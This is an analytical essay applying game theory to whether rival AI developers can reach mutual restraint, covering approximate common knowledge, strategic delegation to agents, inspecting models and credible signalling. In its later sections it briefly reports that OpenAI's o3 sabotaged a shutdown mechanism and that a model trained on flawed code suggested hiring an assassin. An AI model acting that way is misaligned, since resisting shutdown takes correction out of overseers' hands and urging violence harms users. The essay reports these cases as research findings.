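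According to a later paper, *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players, and may hold when players decide for themselves whether to communicate. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a setup in which players can coordinate with, at most, mutual knowledge of the game, because a mediator informs both directly. Suppose the mediator sends each developer a notice that both are cautious, and each notice independently has a 10% chance of getting lost. A developer that gets its notice is then 90% sure that the other did too, which is more than the two-thirds it needs.

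### How close to common knowledge is close enough

The difference between the mediator's notices and the chain of confirmations is easier to see with *common p-belief*, a measure of approximate common knowledge from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). Two players have common p-belief in a fact if both give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to both of them doing so, and so on without end. An equivalent definition avoids the endless list by requiring that some event has occurred and that, whenever it occurs, both players give the event itself a probability of at least p and also give the fact a probability of at least p.

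For two cautious developers, the critical value of p is 2/3. Suppose cautious developers hold back whenever it is common p-belief, with p at least 2/3, that both are cautious. In that case each believes with probability at least 2/3 that the other will hold back, so holding back is its best choice, whatever developers would do in other circumstances. Monderer and Samet's general result applies to strict equilibria, those in which each player would lose by switching. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, for p close enough to 1, the game in which players have doubts about the payoffs has an equilibrium in which they usually behave as they would have without those doubts.

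This explains several of the earlier results. When each developer is independently competitive with probability q, two cautious developers have common p-belief in each other's caution for p up to 1 − q, which is why restraint was possible only when q was at most one third. With the numbers used here for the email game, A's caution is common p-belief for p up to 0.9 without messages but only up to about 0.47 with them, although the messages give each developer more information. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) analyses an example with the same structure as the email game and shows that a fact can be almost certainly true without being common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

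Checking chains of beliefs one at a time can miss a failure of common p-belief. Developer 1 might probably believe that developer 2 probably believes that both are cautious, and chains of every other length might hold too. Morris calls this *iterated* p-belief and shows that it can be almost certain to hold even when common p-belief never does. Common p-belief is stricter because a developer must be confident of several things *at once*. A developer may think it 60% likely that it is right about its rival and 60% likely that its rival is right about it, but much less likely that both are true.

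In 1997, Kajii and Morris asked which equilibria survive every small doubt about payoffs, however the players' information is arranged. They call an equilibrium *robust* if every nearby game has an equilibrium in which the players very probably make the same choices. A nearby game is one of incomplete information, with a common prior, in which the players very probably have the stated payoffs and know their own.

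Mutual aggression between cautious developers passes, because a developer needs only one-third confidence in its rival's aggression to choose aggression itself. Kajii and Morris showed that, when r is less than one half, an event of this kind with prior probability P is common r-belief with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − P)(1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

At r = 1/3, this becomes 1 − 2(1 − P). If there is a 10% chance that the payoffs are not as stated, there is at least an 80% chance that the developers have common 1/3-belief in the stated payoffs. The game has an equilibrium in which both developers are aggressive whenever they have this common belief.

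Mutual restraint fails the test. Suppose that in the email game A is competitive with a probability of only 0.001, and that each message is lost with the same probability. The developers are now 99.9% likely to both be cautious, but restraint still breaks down, because at every stage each developer gives the bad case a probability of just over one half. However, an equilibrium fails the test if it breaks down under even one arrangement of information, however contrived. If the developers' aims were independent, mutual restraint would survive a 0.1% chance of a competitive rival. The result therefore doesn't show that cautious developers will race. An analyst can point out that they might race without saying anything about how their information is arranged, but has to say something about it to predict restraint.

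### When developers measure the same thing imperfectly

Doubt can also spread without an exchange of messages. In 1993, Carlsson and van Damme introduced *global games*, in which players are unsure of the payoffs and each gets a slightly inaccurate signal about them. Suppose x is the payoff from being aggressive against a restrained rival, which is 3 for the cautious developers of the running example. Both developers have the same x, but neither knows it exactly. Each estimates x with a small, independent error, and x could be above 4, in which case aggression is best whatever the rival does.

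A developer whose estimate is above 4 will be aggressive. One whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, provided that no value of x was much likelier than its neighbours to begin with. It therefore gives aggression a probability of at least one half. In general, suppose that any developer with an estimate above some cutoff s is aggressive. At the cutoff, restraint is worth at most 4/2, or 2, if the rival holds back half the time, and aggression is then worth (s + 2)/2. Aggression is better if

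(s + 2)/2 > 2, that is, s > 2.

So as long as the cutoff is above 2, developers just below it will also choose aggression, which lowers the cutoff. It keeps falling until it reaches 2. Two developers that both estimate x at about 3 will therefore race, even if their estimates are almost perfect and neither seriously doubts that the other is cautious.

Carlsson and van Damme's general result is for games in which two players have two choices each. As the errors shrink towards zero, the only choices that survive repeated deletion are those of the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose choice is best for a player that thinks its rival is equally likely to make either choice. The result requires that some possible payoffs make that choice best whatever the rival does, and that a continuous range of possible payoffs connects these to the actual ones, with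 the same equilibrium risk-dominant throughout. In the example, the range from 3 to above 4 meets this condition for aggression. When x is below 2, restraint is risk-dominant, but the argument doesn't show that developers must hold back, because no value of x makes restraint best against an aggressive rival.

The condition matters for AI developers, whose aims and opinions about how much a lead is worth probably vary by degrees. If only two kinds of developer could exist, with x at either 3 or 5, and estimates were never off by more than 0.1, each developer could tell exactly which kind it was dealing with. There would be no intermediate values for the doubt to spread through.

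A modest penalty could make up for some of the missing knowledge. Any fine on aggressive agents above 0.5 would make restraint risk-dominant for two cautious developers, whereas making restraint best whatever a developer believed took a fine of slightly over 2. In the email game, a fine of 0.6 would stop the chain at its first step, because B, having heard nothing, would expect about 1.89 from restraint and 1.87 from aggression if a cautious A held back. An authority that couldn't give developers common knowledge of each other's aims could therefore still protect mutual restraint, with a much lower penalty than it would need to impose restraint on everyone.

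### Doubts that lead to restraint

Restraint can also spread in this way. Suppose A is either cautious or *committed*, meaning that restraint is its best choice whatever B does. It is committed with probability 0.6, in which case its computer sends nothing. If it is cautious, the computers exchange messages as before, but each message now has a 60% chance of being lost. A developer waiting for a message then always assigns a probability of about 0.71 to the earlier of the two possible stages. If B has heard nothing, it is 71% sure that A is committed, so it holds back. A cautious A that has received no confirmation is 71% sure that B has heard nothing and will hold back, so it holds back too. The same reasoning makes restraint the only rationalizable choice at every later stage.

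After a long exchange of messages, the developers in this example know through many levels that both are cautious, just as they do in the original email game. Yet they must hold back in one game and be aggressive in the other, because their choices depend entirely on a kind of developer that both know is absent. Aggression is the greater worry, since it can spread even when the chance of a competitive rival is only one in a thousand. Restraint spreads only if a committed developer was quite likely at the outset, because each stage must be at least twice as likely as the next.

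Weinstein and Yildiz generalised this pattern in their 2007 structure theorem. They assume that the model is rich enough for every choice to be strictly best for some possible kind of player, whatever the others do. For any choice that is rationalizable under a player's beliefs, there are then other beliefs under which it is the *only* rationalizable choice, and these can be almost identical to the original beliefs on however many levels an observer checks. The choice also remains the only rationalizable one under any beliefs sufficiently close to these new ones.

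If both developers are cautious, restraint and aggression are both rationalizable under complete information. An analyst who knew the developers' beliefs to ten levels therefore could not justify predicting either one without assuming something about the levels above. Complete information is one such assumption, but the analyst would still need a rule for choosing between the equilibria. If at least one developer is competitive, aggression is the only rationalizable choice for both. Small doubts don't change this, because aggression remains a cautious developer's only rationalizable choice as long as it is slightly more than one-third confident that its rival is competitive.

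### Whether people reason this way

People do coordinate after exchanging a few messages, so the email game seems to prove too much. Harvey Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, raises this objection to an older puzzle with the same structure. Two generals will win if they attack together, but either would lose by attacking alone, and they can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. By the usual argument, no number of messages would be enough for them to attack. Lederman imagines them explaining to their king that they had exchanged seventeen messages and still weren't ready. He thinks that simpler, more familiar psychology explains why people coordinate, and that common knowledge is a useful idealisation that theorists shouldn't mistake for a fact about people.

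Experiments suggest that people do not follow long chains of reasoning. In a game that Rosemarie Nagel tested in the 1990s, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who followed the reasoning to its end, and expected everyone else to, would pick 0. Very few players did so the first time they played, and many choices fitted only one or two steps of reasoning.

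In the email game, developers with limited reasoning would still hold back some of the time. Suppose a developer that takes no steps of reasoning holds back whenever it is cautious, and a developer that takes k steps expects its rival to take k − 1. With one step, B is aggressive if it has heard nothing, but a cautious A always holds back. With two steps, A is also aggressive if it has received no confirmation, but missing later messages doesn't change what either developer does. Two developers that each take two steps both hold back 73% of the time, the same as if the computers could send only one message and one confirmation. Each further step multiplies this probability by 0.9.

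This reply is reassuring only while reasoning stays shallow. A developer choosing how to train a powerful AI system has more time than a participant in an experiment, and can hire people who know the theory. Not everyone has to reason deeply either, because a developer that merely suspects its rival of reasoning one step further than itself has grounds to be aggressive one stage later. If the first step of reasoning already leads to aggression, as it does when each developer is independently competitive with probability 0.4, shallow reasoning does not help cautious developers who think about their rival's aims at all.

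### Whether anyone has common knowledge

Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge. One objection is that it would require infinitely many beliefs, which a finite mind can't hold. A common answer is that people can hold beliefs without thinking of each one separately. Robert Stalnaker, whom Lederman discusses, points out that most people believe that no human weighs more than 2,001 pounds, or 2,002, and so on, without having considered each claim. Common knowledge can also be defined without an infinite list, since a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge.

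Lederman's own argument is harder to answer. In his 2018 version, two people have a clear view of a sailboat whose mast is 3 metres tall. Lederman argues that they don't have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 1 metre, even though it seems obvious that they do. Eyesight is not perfectly accurate, so if the mast looks 3 metres tall to one person, then for all she knows it looks very slightly shorter to the other. If it does, then for all *he* knows it looks slightly shorter again to her. Enough steps of this kind lead to a mast that looks less than 1 metre tall.

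Developers who judge each other from the same public evidence are in a similar position. Suppose each estimates the other's payoff from lone aggression at 3, but can't rule out that the other's reading of the evidence is higher by 0.1. Eleven such steps lead to an estimate of 4.1, at which a developer is competitive. So it is not common knowledge that both are cautious, even though each is sure that the other is not competitive. The same chain of small errors makes cautious developers race in a global game.

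Critics of the argument deny that every step is always possible. People with normal eyesight may know that certain misperceptions are not happening, in which case the argument fails. Others accept the argument for ordinary people but say that game theory is about ideally rational people, who might know exactly how things appear to each other. That would keep the theory consistent but make its predictions for companies less clear.

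Two cautious developers do not need strict common knowledge, however. They need only common p-belief with p at least two-thirds. A public event may provide this even when a chain of private messages could not. Suppose a trusted body announces that both developers are cautious, and each developer has an independent 95% chance of noticing. A developer that notices is 95% sure that the other has too, and neither needs further confirmation. The announcement must also be convincing. If each developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the other would believe the announcement after noticing it, its confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, which is still enough for restraint. If that chance were 70%, its confidence would be 66.5%, just below two-thirds. A public statement by an AI company could therefore reach every rival and still fail to produce restraint, if each rival suspected that the others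 had dismissed it as publicity.

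## Whether inspecting a trained AI can replace knowing its developer's aims

Rivals may dismiss what an AI developer says about its aims, but they might be able to inspect the agent it has trained. A developer that could see exactly which agent it faced might not need to know the other developer's aims.

Suppose that, in the example of restrained and aggressive agents, developer 1 deploys first and developer 2 inspects that agent before choosing its own. If developer 2 is cautious, it does best to match the agent it finds, and if it is competitive, it trains an aggressive agent regardless of what it finds. Developer 2 doesn't need to know developer 1's aims in either case.

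Developer 1 still needs to know whether developer 2 is cautious or competitive. If it deploys an aggressive agent, it gets 2, because either kind of rival will respond with aggression. If it deploys a restrained agent, it gets 4 against a cautious rival and 0 against a competitive one, so it does better with restraint if it is more than 50% confident that developer 2 is cautious. This holds even if developer 1 is competitive, because it can no longer be aggressive against a restrained rival. When the two chose simultaneously and knew each other's aims, any pair that included a competitive developer ended in mutual aggression. Now both can get 4 if the competitive developer goes first and its rival is cautious.

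### Giving an agent different goals

A competitive developer that deploys a restrained agent has chosen an agent that will pass up gains the developer wants. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that openly handing a decision to a military commander of known motivation can make a threat more credible. Vickers, in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), considers a monopolist facing a possible competitor. The competitor would lose money by entering the market if the monopolist fought back, but once it had entered, the monopolist would earn more by tolerating it. A threat to fight is therefore not credible if the monopolist cares only about profit. If a manager known to enjoy a fight ran the company, the competitor would stay out.

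Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, work out what happens when two firms both do this. The owners are the principals and their managers are the agents. Each owner first tells its manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

The managers then learn each other's instructions and choose how much to produce. Since profit is revenue minus cost, a manager with these instructions behaves as if each unit cost α times its actual cost. An α below 1 therefore makes the manager produce more than a profit-maximiser would.

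Suppose the price is 24 minus the two firms' total output and each unit costs 12 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results.

| Managers' instructions | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 and 16 |
| Only manager 1 also values sales (α = 0.75) | 6 and 3 | 15 | 18 and 9 |
| Both also value sales (α = 0.8) | 4.8 and 4.8 | 14.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

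When only owner 1 changes its manager's goals, it gains because manager 2 sees that its rival will produce a lot and so produces less. When both owners do it, both earn less than if neither had. Owner 2 cannot avoid this loss by keeping a profit-maximising manager, because it would then earn only 10.24 against a rival with an α of 0.8.

The managers have to know demand, costs and each other's instructions, but they don't need to know what the owners want. The owners have a harder problem because they choose simultaneously, so each has to predict the other's choice. In this example, owner 1's best α is 1 − α₂/4, where α₂ is owner 2's choice. Owner 1 should choose 0.75 if it expects a profit-maximising manager (α₂ = 1) and 0.8 if it expects an α₂ of 0.8. Fershtman and Judd can predict α₂ because they assume that both owners want only profit.

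Suppose that owner 2 values sales for their own sake and sets α₂ at 0.4, while owner 1 expects α₂ to be 0.8 and sets α₁ at 0.8. Manager 1 sees manager 2's instructions and cuts its output to 3.2, the best choice under its own instructions, and firm 1 earns 2.56. If owner 1 had known owner 2's aims and foreseen the choice, it would have set α₁ at 0.9 and earned 2.88. An agent can adapt to an unexpected rival, but it still pursues goals that its principal chose based on a wrong forecast.

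An owner could instead order its manager to produce 4 whatever happens. The other owner would then gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because the first firm would not cut its output in response. Fershtman and Judd think owners would avoid such orders when demand is uncertain, because the manager could not respond to new information. They also find that the incentive to distort managers' goals fades as the number of firms grows.

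If the firms sell different products and compete on price, the distortion is reversed. Each owner wants a manager who will keep prices high, because this encourages the rival's manager to raise prices too, and both firms earn more than they would with profit-maximising managers. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation makes quantity competition more competitive and price competition more collusive. Two cautious developers resemble firms that compete on price, because each responds to restraint with restraint. Developers with Chicken payoffs resemble firms that compete on quantity, and have reason to train agents tougher than themselves.

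AI could make these distortions larger. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) remarks that whoever designs an agent's algorithm has a strong power of commitment and "might as well use it". In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that someone hiring a human negotiator can choose from only a limited range of temperaments, whereas a developer could in theory give an AI almost any preferences. They warn of a "race to the bottom" in which both sides choose such stubborn agents that the agents destroy the gains they were supposed to divide. They treat as a separate question which preferences evolution would select when no principal chooses them, which Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) analyse.

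### Agents that rivals cannot see clearly

An owner gains nothing from changing its manager's goals in secret. Suppose owner 1 secretly sets α at 0.75. Manager 2 still produces 4, but manager 1 produces 5.5, and firm 1 earns 13.75 instead of 16. Neither owner would do this, so both firms produce 4 and earn 16, and in this example secrecy benefits them both.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if two things are common knowledge: that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects that these conditions will usually fail. When they do, contract terms that a principal adopts only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent to a strategy against rivals. An AI equivalent might be a trait that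 every developer's training methods are known to produce, whatever the developer wants.

A rival may also draw conclusions just from the fact that someone has hired an agent. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), player 1 can offer player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6, and neither gets anything if player 2 refuses. Player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 offers $1. Now suppose player 2 can pay an agent to respond instead, under a contract that player 1 cannot read. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1, while a lenient one rewards it for accepting any offer. Player 1 does better to offer $5 if he thinks the chance of a lenient contract is below 20%. He may reason that nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they could accept themselves, so the contract must be tough. In other equilibria, player 2 hires nobody because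 player 1 would assume a lenient contract, but Koçkesen and Ok consider that assumption unreasonable.

This reasoning is less helpful for AI developers. A developer cannot do its AI system's work by hand, so its decision to deploy an agent reveals little about the agent's goals. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) find other situations in which hidden delegation benefits the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives its agent incentives or instructions, whether the players might meet again, and how likely the rival is to find out about the arrangement.

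Inspecting a rival's agent can lose its value if the inspection is even slightly unreliable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that slight noise in the observation of a first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose that developer 1 is competitive, developer 2 is cautious, and inspection is wrong 1% of the time. If developer 2 were certain that developer 1 would deploy a restrained agent, it would attribute any report of aggression to error and hold back anyway. But developer 1 could then deploy an aggressive agent and get 5. Mutual aggression is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither developer randomises, as it would be without inspection.

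Van Damme and Hurkens reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on ruling out randomisation. In one equilibrium of the same example, developer 1 deploys a restrained agent about 99.5% of the time. Developer 2 holds back whenever the inspection shows restraint, and about two-thirds of the time when it shows aggression. Developer 1 then averages about 3.99, almost as much as with perfect inspection. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

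Less accurate inspections create a more ordinary difficulty, because a developer then has to combine the result with what it already believed. Suppose an inspection gives the right answer with probability r, whichever kind of agent it examines, and it reports restraint. A cautious developer still needs to be two-thirds confident before it holds back. By Bayes' rule, it reaches that level only if it had already put the chance of a restrained agent at

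2(1 − r)/(2 − r)

or more.

| Accuracy of the inspection | Confidence in restraint needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 67% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

Before an inspection, a developer's confidence in its rival's AI depends largely on what it thinks the rival wants. If the inspection is 99% accurate, even a developer with a very low opinion of its rival could accept the result, but if it is only 60% accurate, the developer would need to know almost as much about the rival's aims as it would without the inspection.

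### Agents that read each other's code

Two firms with visible agents can earn more than the 11.52 each in the quantity example. If each produced only 3, both would earn 18. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when the players' contracts with their agents are common knowledge, any efficient outcome can become the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that does not rely on threats nobody would carry out. An analyst who knows that agents will be visible, and what both principals want, must therefore still find out which contracts the principals can write.

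Software agents can also make their behaviour depend on each other's code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes one such framework, Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004). Each principal submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move, as the programs used for safe Pareto improvements do. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

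In the running example, each developer could submit a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy and is aggressive otherwise. If both submit this program, both get 4. A developer that submitted anything else would face aggression and get at most 2, so the pair is an equilibrium even if both developers are competitive. Each needs to know only that the other prefers mutual restraint to mutual aggression, not whether it is cautious or competitive.

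But they do need to agree on the code because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, any difference between the two copies leads to aggression. They describe a more robust program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The 1% chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. A competitive developer facing this program would do better to submit it too and get 4 than to respond with constant aggression and get about 2.03.

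The robust program requires less agreement about code than the exact-copy program, but more knowledge of aims. If lone aggression were worth 10 to a rival instead of 5, the rival could submit a program that held back at random three-quarters of the time. The robust program would also hold back about three-quarters of the time, but often at different moments, and the rival would average about 4.26. In this game, a developer can rely on the robust program only if it knows that lone aggression is worth less than about 8 to its rival. The exact-copy program would prevent this exploitation however much lone aggression was worth.

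In other games, principals need to know more about payoffs to choose suitable programs. Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* cites a result for two players who have complete information and can make their commitments conditional on each other's. In equilibrium, they can reach any combination of outcomes that gives each player at least its *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. A developer must know its rival's utility function to work out the rival's minmax payoff and which agreements the rival would accept. The paper also cites later work that extends the approach to incomplete information.

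### Good agents and bad outcomes

Even someone who can read an agent's goals perfectly may not be able to tell how well it will do against other agents. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of *control*, where an agent does not act as its principal wants, from problems of *cooperation*, where agents work badly together. Each can be a problem of alignment, if the parties want different things, or of capabilities, if they are bad at getting what they want. They also prove that the principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount of welfare in a game's only equilibrium, even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and pursues them perfectly. In a mild example, two competitive developers with perfectly aligned agents each get 2 instead of 4.

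Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents have nearly the same goal as the people they serve. The agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the service's quality. Each agent's utility is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other agent then has a reason to choose 5, and so on, until both choose 0. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find that its utility was always within 4 points of the service's quality.

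Sourbut and colleagues' measures can show whether a given set of agents will serve its principals badly, and whether the cause is misalignment or poor cooperation. Their work does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, so an analyst still needs a model like Fershtman and Judd's to predict which agents the principals will choose.

### What a rival can read in a current AI system

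A rival could try to learn an AI system's goals by studying its weights (the numbers that training produces), reading what the developer has published about it, or observing what it does. Hadfield and Koh, writing at the end of 2025, give reasons to doubt all three methods.

Anyone can download the weights of some models, but having the weights is not the same as knowing the goals. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and Hadfield and Koh write that how and why such networks work is still largely mysterious. Two developers could still use the weights to run something like the exact-copy program, since a computer can check that two files are identical without interpreting them. The check would also have to cover the system prompt (the usually hidden instructions that a developer adds to each user's request) and any filters on the system's output, because these can make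 systems with identical weights behave differently.

A developer can also publish the principles it trains a model to follow. Hadfield and Koh describe a method that trains the model to choose outputs it predicts will fit such principles. But they compare specifying goals for an AI to writing an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. The published principles are evidence of what an honest developer was trying to build, but much weaker evidence of what the system will do in situations they do not clearly cover.

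The evidence from behaviour is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility. If that held generally, a rival could estimate a model's utility function by offering it choices. But they also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who questioned in the same year whether the models have stable preferences. There is little research on whether the models have stable beliefs or what they believe about others' beliefs, and there are few tests of how AI agents behave with each other. A rival would want to know all of this before relying on an agent's restraint.

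A test in one area can also miss what an agent would do in another. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws. The model then suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. Testing only the model's code would not have revealed this behavior. Hadfield and Koh add that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

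What counts as the agent may be unclear. Conitzer notes that a manufacturer may use data from many of its self-driving cars to update the software in all of them together, so it is awkward to treat each car as a separate agent. A rival that inspected one car would learn about one version of a larger system, which the manufacturer could change the next day.

### From the agent back to its developer

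Even a rival that could read an agent's goals would know little about its developer's aims if training were imprecise. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh mention, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, but it would be rash to conclude that OpenAI wanted it to. Small errors can matter a great deal. Sourbut and colleagues propose a family of alignment measures that run from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. If the four outcomes of the running example have equal weight and the measure uses Euclidean distance, a competitive agent's alignment with a cautious developer is about 0.78, but the agent would still be aggressive towards a restrained rival when its developer would have wanted restraint.

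Even if training were precise, inspecting an agent would not be enough to identify its developer's aims, because a developer may choose its agent's goals for their effect on rivals. In the quantity example, an owner that wants only profit gives its manager an α of 0.8 because it expects its rival to do the same. Another owner might value sales for their own sake, to exactly the degree that an α of 0.8 expresses, and give its manager its own goals. The two managers would have identical instructions, so a rival that read them could not tell which kind of owner it faced.

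The two owners would act differently if the rival replaced its manager with one under orders to produce exactly 4. The owner that wants only profit would no longer gain from an aggressive manager, so it would change α to 1 and its firm would also produce 4. The owner that values sales would leave α at 0.8, and its firm would produce 5.2. A rival can respond to the present manager without knowing the owner's aims, but it needs to know them to predict how the next manager would behave.

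An AI developer may replace its agent soon after the inspection. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change their managers' contracts, which gives rivals time to learn them. Koçkesen and Ok rule out changes after the game begins, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible. A developer that can retrain its model or edit the system prompt has not made this kind of commitment.

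Suppose developer 1 shows developer 2 a restrained agent, waits for developer 2 to deploy its own, and can then replace the agent it showed. If developer 2 has deployed a restrained agent, a competitive developer 1 will switch to an aggressive one, which raises its payoff from 4 to 5. A cautious developer 1 will not, because switching would give it only 3. If developer 2 has deployed an aggressive agent, either kind of developer 1 will switch to an aggressive one too. Developer 2 now in effect moves first. However accurate its inspection was, it does better by deploying a restrained agent only if it is more than 50% confident that developer 1 is cautious.

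## Whether developers can credibly reveal their aims

If a rival can't infer a developer's aims from its agent, asking the developer would help little, because both types of developer in the running example would claim to be cautious. Economists call such a claim *cheap talk*, because making it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can be informative if senders with different aims want different responses, but here both types want the rival to hold back.

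Statements of intention have the same weakness, even if everyone knows that both developers are cautious. A developer that doubts the other and has privately decided to train an aggressive agent would also promise restraint, because it gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other doesn't. The promise is therefore not evidence of what the speaker has decided. Talking can still help two cautious developers settle on one equilibrium, since neither gains by breaking an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

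People may be more open than the theory predicts. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested cheap talk and verifiable disclosure in one experimental framework. Participants followed the main qualitative predictions, but some senders communicated more than predicted.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is informative if only developers with certain aims would pay for it. Suppose everyone knows that developer 2 is cautious, and developer 1 can publicly spend an amount k before the two choose their agents. Suppose also that developer 2 would believe developer 1 is cautious if it spends k and competitive if it doesn't. Being trusted raises a cautious developer 1's payoff from 2 to 4, so it would spend up to 2. It raises a competitive developer 1's payoff from 2 to 5, so it would spend up to 3. To separate the two types, k would have to be at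 most 2 and at least 3, which is impossible. The competitive developer can always match the cautious one's spending because it gains more from being trusted.

A developer can signal that it is cautious by doing something that would lower a competitive developer's payoff more than its own. Suppose developer 1 can delay a product by six months, which lowers its payoff by 1 if it is cautious but by 3.5 if it is competitive, because a competitive developer cares more about being ahead. A cautious developer would delay and get 3 instead of 2. A competitive one would get only 1.5 by delaying, so it wouldn't. But developer 2 needs to know roughly how much the delay lowers each type's payoff. If it lowered a competitive developer's payoff by only 2.5, that developer would delay as well and then train an aggressive agent.

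Developer 1 could instead pay a deposit that it loses if its agent turns out to be aggressive. With a deposit of 0.5, a competitive developer would pay, train an aggressive agent anyway and get 4.5. A deposit of 1.5 works like the earlier fine of 1.5, so a competitive developer would pay it and train a restrained agent against a restrained rival. A cautious developer would also pay either deposit, so paying doesn't reveal developer 1's aims. However, a large enough deposit makes mutual restraint an equilibrium whatever those aims are. Enforcing the deposit requires someone who can recognise an aggressive agent, which is a different task from finding out what its developer wants.

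Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can reveal information in small steps. In the repeated games of *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), players reveal information by choosing actions with lower short-run payoffs, and one side's later disclosures compensate the other for its earlier losses. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), which models a seller with private costs, suggests caution about long track records. A seller that profits from this secrecy always reveals some information, but in some equilibria high-cost sellers profit from it an unlimited number of times without losing their informational advantage.

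### Asking through a mediator

Developers might tell a neutral mediator what they would not tell each other. Under the *revelation principle*, for any procedure and any Bayesian Nash equilibrium of it, there is a procedure with the same outcomes in which players report their types to a mediator and honesty is an equilibrium. An analyst can therefore find the limits of all such schemes by studying only those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The principle assumes that the mediator can commit in advance to how it will use the reports, and that any type of player can make any report. It does not guarantee that players will reach the honest equilibrium if there are others.

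Suppose each developer is independently competitive with probability 0.4 and otherwise cautious. A mediator asks both for their types, then privately advises each on which agent to train. Let r and b be the chances that it advises a cautious developer to hold back when the rival reports being cautious and competitive, respectively. A competitive developer wants its rival to hold back, so it will report its type honestly only if b is at least as large as r. But then a cautious developer advised to hold back still faces at least a 40% chance that its rival is competitive. It can be at most 60% confident that the rival will hold back, and it would need to be two-thirds confident to hold back itself, so it will ignore the advice. No scheme based only on talk, however many rounds it has, can produce restraint in this case.

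A mediator that can enforce contracts and arrange payments can do more, but in 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that it faces limits too. In their theorem, a seller owns an item that a buyer may value more, and each knows only their own value. The theorem assumes that:

- the two values are independent and come from continuous distributions whose ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile;
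- both parties care only about their expected gain in money;
- either can refuse to take part after learning their own value;
- no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade.

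The theorem would apply most directly if one AI developer offered to buy another's project and neither knew what the project was worth to the other. It doesn't apply if a government subsidises the deal or compels the parties to take part. Full efficiency can also be possible if the parties' values are correlated or if there are only a few values each could have. The theorem also doesn't rule out an enforceable agreement on mutual restraint in the running example. Both developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual aggression whatever their aims, so the agreement needn't depend on what they report about those aims. However, a competitive developer might refuse to sign if it expected its rival to hold back anyway.

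### Evidence that others can check

With *verifiable disclosure*, a developer can stay silent or prove its type, but cannot prove something false. Economists have found that this often leads to *unravelling*. The players with the most favourable evidence disclose it, which makes everyone who stays silent look worse. Those with the next most favourable evidence then disclose theirs, and so on. Unravelling can fail if disclosure is expensive or otherwise harms the discloser, or if others are unsure whether a silent player has any evidence to show.

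It can also fail when both developers need to prove their aims. Suppose again that each developer is competitive with probability 0.4, and that each expects the other to stay silent and train an aggressive agent. If one cautious developer proves that it is cautious, it still doesn't know its rival's type, so it will still train an aggressive agent. Its rival can foresee this and does the same, unless it replies with its own proof. In another equilibrium, all cautious developers disclose at the same time, silence identifies a competitive developer, and cautious developers get 3.2 on average instead of 2.

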